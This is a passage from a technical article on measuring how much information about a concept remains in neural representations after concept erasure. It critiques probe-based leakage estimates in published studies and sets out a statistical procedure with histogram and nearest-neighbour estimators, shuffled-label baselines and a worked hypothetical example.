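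| All samples, observed frequencies | Raw leakage | 0.025 | 0.0015 | 6% |
| All samples, equal class weights | Equal-weight information | 0.216 | 0.037 | 17% |
| Common class cut to 100 | Equal-weight information | 0.216 | 0.073 | 34% |

Rebalancing makes the true mutual information nearly nine times as large, but it increases the bias by an even larger factor. The relative noise hardly changes. Chance variation in how many of the 100 rare samples lie beyond ±1 gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 11% of the true value with the observed frequencies and about 13% with equal weights. Averaging over many random subsamples of the common class reduces the noise from subsampling, but not the noise from the rare class, because each repetition uses the same 100 rare samples.

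*Stratified resampling* draws a fixed number of samples from each class, so the quantity it estimates depends on those numbers. Drawing in the observed proportions preserves raw leakage and guarantees that every draw includes the rare class. A stratified draw of 1,000 samples from these 10,000 always contains 10 rare ones. A little under 1% of simple random draws of that size would contain three or fewer, which is too few for Ross's formula with k = 3.

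Drawing equal numbers from each class estimates the equal-weight quantity, but repeating rare samples to match the common class makes nearest-neighbor estimates useless. Expanding 100 samples to 9,900 produces about 99 copies of each, and the tiny noise added to break ties turns the copies into tight clusters. Each rare sample's nearest neighbors are then its own copies, so the classes appear almost perfectly separated. With k = 3, Ross's estimate for the running example averages about 0.67 nats instead of 0.216. For a label unrelated to the representation, it averages about 0.64 nats instead of zero.

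## Measuring leakage in concept-erasure experiments

Several erasure studies define success as zero mutual information between the representation and the label, but measure it by training a probe. The probe's loss gives a lower bound on leakage. The probe's output can also be used as the input to histogram and nearest-neighbor estimators, which work well on one-dimensional data.

### What erasure studies report

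In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Chowdhury and colleagues define perfect erasure as I(X;Z) = 0, where X is the edited representation. They compared erasers on artificial data in which each of two classes had its own finite set of random points in three dimensions, and drew 10,000 samples per class. After each edit, they trained scikit-learn's default multilayer perceptron (MLP) to predict the label. They used its predictions to estimate *V-information*, the reduction in uncertainty that a given family of predictors can achieve. They describe this as a lower bound on mutual information.

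The bound can be far too low. No point belongs to both classes, so before editing each point determines its label and the leakage is log 2, or 0.693 nats. LEACE flattens the points onto a plane. They almost surely remain distinct, so the true leakage is still 0.693 nats. The same holds for any nonlinear eraser that moves the points close together without merging points from different classes. Two neural erasers in the comparison, FaRM and KRaM, brought the classifier's estimate close to zero. But Saillenfest and Lemberger note in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that these methods learn invertible functions, which training makes only nearly non-invertible. In exact arithmetic, they may therefore have removed no information.

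Chowdhury and colleagues then erased gender from word vectors and religion from 3,072-dimensional text embeddings. They say mutual information is hard to estimate accurately in high dimensions, and for these data they used reconstruction error instead to measure how much other content survived. They still reported leakage as mutual information.

Saillenfest and Lemberger report probe accuracy and *description length*, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the representations, using a probe's predictions as the code. Better erasure should lower the accuracy and raise the description length. For gender in online biographies, the two measures put three erasers in opposite orders:

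| Eraser | Probe accuracy | Description length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 2.7 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 193.5 |

Always guessing the majority gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Density matching, the paper's own method, erases best when measured by accuracy and worst when measured by description length.

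Their results on tweets suggest one reason for such disagreements. The label was the writer's dialect, and the 176,000 tweets were split evenly between two dialects. Encoding a balanced binary label without the representation takes one bit, so encoding all the labels takes at most 176 kilobits. After erasure, the reported description lengths were between 309 and 336 kilobits, much more than a code that ignores the representation would need, presumably because the probe overfitted and made confident mistakes. Differences between erasers on this measure may partly reflect how overconfident the probe became.

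Avitan and colleagues report a fresh MLP's test accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the majority class, and count an erasure as "at chance" if the two are within 0.5 percentage points. Their test sets contained 2,400 texts or 300 images. For a balanced label, a probe that guesses at random has an accuracy with a standard deviation of about 1 point on 2,400 examples and 2.9 points on 300. The 0.5-point threshold is much smaller than this, so many individual verdicts could change with a new test set. (A probe that always names the majority class meets the threshold every time.)

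Their selection rule also favors low values. An iterative eraser produces a series of edited representations, and they report the one whose test accuracy is closest to chance, among those that do limited damage to other concepts. Suppose ten steps all have a true accuracy 2 points above chance, with independent errors of 1 point. The step with the measured accuracy closest to chance would then appear only about half a point above it. The real effect is smaller because the steps share a test set, so their errors are partly shared. Choosing the step on separate validation data would avoid this bias.

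Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also require zero mutual information in their definition of perfect nonlinear erasure. They train each probe three times and report the highest accuracy, so that a poorly trained probe does not make erasure look successful. Their probe has five hidden layers, and they warn that the single-layer MLP common in earlier work understates leakage. They train each eraser five times and report the run that best balances low leakage with high accuracy on the main task, so their reported results are better than those of a typical run.

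### The lower bound from a probe's loss

Suppose a probe assigns probability q(z|x) to label z after seeing x. Its *cross-entropy* is the average of −log q(z|x) over inputs and their true labels. This average splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Z|X) + average KL( p(·|X) ‖ q(·|X) )

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal observer. The second measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Subtracting from the label entropy gives

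H(Z) − cross-entropy ≤ I(X;Z)

The difference is a lower bound on leakage, and equals it only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right.

In the running example, class 0 is uniform on [−1, 1], class 1 is uniform on [−2, 2], and the leakage is 0.216 nats. Three probes all guess class 1 if |x| exceeds 1 and class 0 otherwise. They are all right 75% of the time, and they all assign class 1 a probability of at least 99% in the outer region. They differ in the probability they assign to class 0 in the inner region, where the true probability is 2/3.

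| Probability given to class 0 in the inner region | Lower bound (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2/3 (correct) | 0.21–0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | −0.08 |

The formula correctly gives a negative bound when the probe's probabilities are worse than predictions made without the representation, as seems to have happened with the tweets.

A classifier's accuracy does not depend on its confidence, but it only loosely determines how much information leaks. Suppose the best possible classifier for a balanced binary label is right 50.5% of the time. If every input shifts the odds slightly, the leakage is 0.00005 nats. If 1% of inputs reveal the label completely and the rest reveal nothing, the accuracy is the same but the leakage is 0.0069 nats, about 140 times as much. With unbalanced classes, the best classifier may do no better than always guessing the majority class, even when there is leakage. When class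 0 makes up 10% of the running example, class 1 is more likely at every x, so the best classifier always guesses class 1, although the leakage is 0.064 nats.

The inequality holds for the probe's true cross-entropy, which researchers have to estimate from a finite test set. For a fixed probe, the average loss on new samples is an unbiased estimate, but it can be too low by chance, and then the estimated lower bound can exceed the leakage. In the running example, the loss of a probe that outputs the correct probabilities has a standard deviation of about 0.39 nats per sample, so the standard error is 0.004 nats with 10,000 test samples and 0.023 nats with 300.

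Measuring the loss on the probe's own training data is worse, because it makes the estimate too high on average. If an ordinary logistic regression is trained on 7,200 samples to predict an unrelated label from 768 coordinates, the estimate from its training loss is about 768/(2 × 7,200) = 0.05 nats. On new samples, the estimate is about −0.05 nats or lower. A held-out estimate near or below zero can therefore result from overfitting as well as from successful erasure.

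### Faces after linear erasure

He and colleagues tested how much information about a concept remains after LEACE is applied to representations of images from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling or wearing earrings. They used four image encoders, each producing 768 coordinates, and 85 pairs of attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the concept to erase (Z) and the other was the legitimate task (W). They chose the candidate pairs before the main experiment and kept those with enough images for every combination of the two attributes' values.

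The measure of leakage is AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random image with the attribute than to a random image without it. A probe that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, however rare the attribute is. The table gives the range of AUROC across encoders after erasure with LEACE.

| Probe | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The data used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
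| Linear | New people | 0.538–0.554 |
| MLP | New people | 0.863–0.903 |
| Linear or MLP, told the second attribute | New people, compared within each value of W | 0.860–0.900 |

The first row provides no evidence of erasure, because equal class means on the fitting data guarantee it.

The second row is slightly above chance because the means in a sample are not quite the population means. He and colleagues derive a rough upper limit for the resulting AUROC:

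Φ( √( (d − 1) / (2n p(1 − p)) ) )

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, d is the number of coordinates, n is the number of samples used to fit the eraser, and p is the frequency of the attribute. Their splits left roughly 93,000 images for fitting. For an attribute that half the images have, the formula gives 0.551, close to what they observed. Most of the linear signal on new people could therefore come from the finite fitting sample.

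The MLP results are too high for that explanation. Within groups that share the second attribute, the MLP kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of its original advantage over chance after LEACE. AUROC has no fixed equivalent in nats, but a simple case gives a sense of scale. If the probe's scores were normally distributed with equal variance in two equally common classes, an AUROC of 0.86 would correspond to 0.23 nats and 0.90 to 0.29 nats. The linear probe's 0.538 to 0.554 would correspond to only 0.002 to 0.005 nats.

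### Leakage when a second attribute is known

The last row of the table concerns *conditional leakage*, I(X;Z|W), where the observer already knows W. If W has a few possible values, it is a weighted average of the leakage within each group:

I(X;Z|W) = Σ_w p(w) I(X;Z | W = w)

The information that X and W together provide about Z is then I(W;Z) + I(X;Z|W). The first term is the information from W alone, which no edit to the representation can remove.

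That term can be large, as in the chest X-rays of He and colleagues. Among 19,237 images, 39% of those with a collapsed lung show a chest tube, compared with 1% of the others. The chest-tube label has an entropy of 0.264 nats, and the diagnosis alone accounts for 0.104 of them, so conditional leakage can be at most the remaining 0.160 nats.

Either kind of leakage can exceed the other. If X is a copy of W, it carries the same information about Z as W does, but adds none once W is known. He and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, in which W and Z are independent coin flips and X records whether they differ. X is then independent of Z, so ordinary leakage is zero. But anyone who knows W can work out Z from X, so conditional leakage is 0.693 nats.

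This matters when researchers compare a probe's performance with how well the task label alone predicts the concept. On the X-rays, the diagnosis alone predicts chest-tube status with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, a probe given only the representation scored lower, at 0.804, but the representation still added information to the diagnosis. A probe given both reached 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis alone would give 0.5.

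The choice of measure can also change which eraser looks better. He and colleagues built a version of LEACE that equalizes the class means within each diagnosis instead of overall. It leaked more than standard LEACE by the ordinary measure (AUROC 0.857 against 0.804), but about the same within diagnoses (0.767 against 0.771). It also preserved much more of the linear signal about the diagnosis.

Another method did worse than no erasure. It subtracts the part of each embedding that the protected attribute predicts. Because it needs that attribute as an input, the data processing inequality does not prevent its output from revealing more about the attribute than the original embedding does. Across three encoders, it raised the MLP's AUROC within diagnoses from 0.80–0.88 to 0.88–0.95.

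On CelebA, conditioning on the second attribute hardly changed the results. The ordinary AUROC was higher than the conditional one by about 0.003 on average, and by up to 0.010 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. Most of the CelebA leakage can therefore be detected without knowing W. The X-ray results are better evidence that an ordinary measurement can mislead.

Histogram and neighbor estimators can measure conditional leakage by running separately in each group and averaging the results, but this increases bias or noise. For a histogram, two groups double the usual bias to about (B − 1)(K − 1)/N. The rarest combination of label and group also needs enough samples, and only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung.

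### A measurement procedure

The following procedure combines a probe with the earlier estimators. It assumes a trained eraser that does not take the label as an input.

1. **Split the data into three parts.** Use one part to fit the eraser, one to train and select the probe, and one to estimate leakage. Reusing the eraser's data hides errors in its fit, as with the in-sample linear probe on CelebA. Reusing the probe's data counts overfitting as leakage. If several samples come from one person, keep them together. Otherwise, a probe can learn to recognize individuals and recall their labels.

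2. **Choose the settings before looking at the results.** Fix the rule for scaling coordinates, since a change of scale alone can shift a fixed-bin estimate, and space the label codes far apart if the estimator measures distances between labels. Choose the range of bin counts or neighbor counts as well. He and colleagues fixed their splits, probes, measures and decision rules in a written plan before their main experiment.

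3. **Reduce the representation to a few numbers.** Histograms and neighbor methods need few coordinates, so train a nonlinear probe and use its score, such as the log odds it assigns to one class, as a new one-dimensional representation. The information in the score is also a lower bound on leakage. Unlike the bound from cross-entropy, this one does not suffer if the probe is overconfident but ranks the inputs correctly. In the running example, all three probes above would give scores that carry the full 0.216 nats.

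4. **Train a new probe after erasure, with the same design and training budget.** The old probe looks for signals that the eraser may have removed, and can miss others. Avitan and colleagues retrain their probe during erasure for this reason. Apply the same estimator settings before and after. For equal-count bins, this means the same number of bins, with new edges for each set of scores.

5. **Vary the number of bins or neighbors.** A result that depends strongly on the setting may reflect sampling bias or coarse-graining error. Report the whole range instead of the setting with the lowest leakage.

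6. **Repeat the estimate with shuffled labels.** Keep the scores fixed, reassign the labels at random and run the estimator again, perhaps 200 times, to see what chance alone produces. If all of a person's samples share a label, shuffle labels between people, not between samples, or the chance results will vary too little. To test conditional leakage, shuffle only within each value of W. Shuffling across the whole dataset would also destroy the association between W and Z, which is not what the test is about.

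7. **Report an interval.** With a nearest-neighbor estimator, do not resample with replacement, since repeated samples become each other's neighbors. One alternative is to divide the estimation data into ten separate parts, estimate leakage in each, and divide the standard deviation of the ten results by √10. Training the eraser and probe again on new splits captures the variation that this interval leaves out.

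8. **Report the label entropy, the class counts and any negative estimates.** The entropy shows how large the leakage could have been, and the class counts show whether a rare class limits the estimate. Turn off any rule that replaces negative values with zero, or say that the software applied one.

He and colleagues used a more demanding form of shuffling. They shuffled the concept label within each value of W in the probe's *training* data, retrained the probe and tested it on the true labels. This measures how far the AUROC of a probe that learned from noise can stray from chance. They took the 97.5th percentile of these AUROCs as the noise level, which was 0.523 for CelebA but 0.579 for the X-rays, where one combination was rare. An AUROC of 0.55 within groups would be evidence of leakage in CelebA but not in the X-rays. Retraining the probe takes much longer than shuffling fixed scores,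 but it also accounts for chance variation in training.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose a team wants to erase a binary concept from a layer with 768 coordinates. The numbers in this invented example are calculated. The team has 30,000 samples from different people and puts 10,000 in each of the three parts. Both classes are equally common, so the label entropy is 0.693 nats.

Before erasure, the probe's scores are normally distributed in each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and means 3 apart, and the probe is right 93% of the time. After erasure, a newly trained probe gives means only 0.3 apart and is right 56% of the time. The true mutual information between its score and the concept label is then 0.011 nats.

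The team runs equal-count histograms and Ross's nearest-neighbor estimator on the 10,000 estimation samples. The table gives average results in nats. The last column gives the range containing 95% of results for shuffled labels.

| Setting | Before erasure | After erasure | Shuffled labels after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bins | 0.49 | 0.0097 | 0.0000 to 0.0005 |
| 16 bins | 0.52 | 0.0116 | 0.0003 to 0.0014 |
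| 64 bins | 0.53 | 0.0142 | 0.0021 to 0.0043 |
| Ross, k = 3 | 0.53 | 0.011 | about −0.011 to 0.011 |
| Ross, k = 100 | 0.53 | 0.011 | about −0.002 to 0.002 |

The histogram estimates after erasure seem to rise steadily with the number of bins. Much of that rise is bias, which also appears with shuffled labels. Subtracting the average estimate from shuffled labels leaves 0.0096, 0.0109 and 0.0111 nats, so the corrected estimate has nearly leveled off by 16 bins. Subtraction is safe here because even the finest histogram has about 78 samples of each class per bin.

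The choice of k hardly matters before erasure. After erasure, Ross's estimator with k = 3 is right on average but too noisy to be useful. A typical result falls near the edge of the range of estimates from shuffled labels, so the team could easily conclude that no leakage remains. With k = 100, the estimator clearly detects the remaining leakage.

The standard error at 16 bins is about 0.0015 nats. The team could report that the score still carries 0.011 nats about the concept, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.014, out of a label entropy of 0.693. Erasure removed about 98% of the information that the first probe found. This percentage applies only to the probes' scores, because the full representation may contain more information than either probe detected.

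### When the result looks like shuffled labels

Suppose the team tries a second eraser and gets 0.0009 nats with 16 bins, inside the shuffled range of 0.0003 to 0.0014. The binned score then shows no more association with the concept than chance would produce in 10,000 samples, but this does not establish that the leakage is zero. If the true value for the binned score were about 0.001 nats, the estimate would exceed the shuffled range roughly 80% of the time, so the test would probably have detected leakage of that size or more but could easily miss smaller amounts. For scores like those in the example, 0.001 nats corresponds to an accuracy of about 52%.

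The team can check this detection limit by adding a known amount of leakage. It shuffles the labels, adds a small constant to the score of every sample now labeled class 1, and runs the estimator again. The smallest constant that reliably moves the estimate outside the range obtained from shuffled labels alone shows how sensitive the measurement is. This check also reveals settings that return nearly the same number for any labels, such as bins with one sample each.

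Adding artificial leakage to the score tests only the last stage of the measurement. If the probe failed to learn a pattern in the 768 coordinates, its score doesn't reflect that pattern, and no choice of bins or neighbors can recover it. The team can also test the probe by adding a weak nonlinear signal about the shuffled labels to the activations and retraining the probe from scratch, although a probe that finds this signal may still miss a different one.
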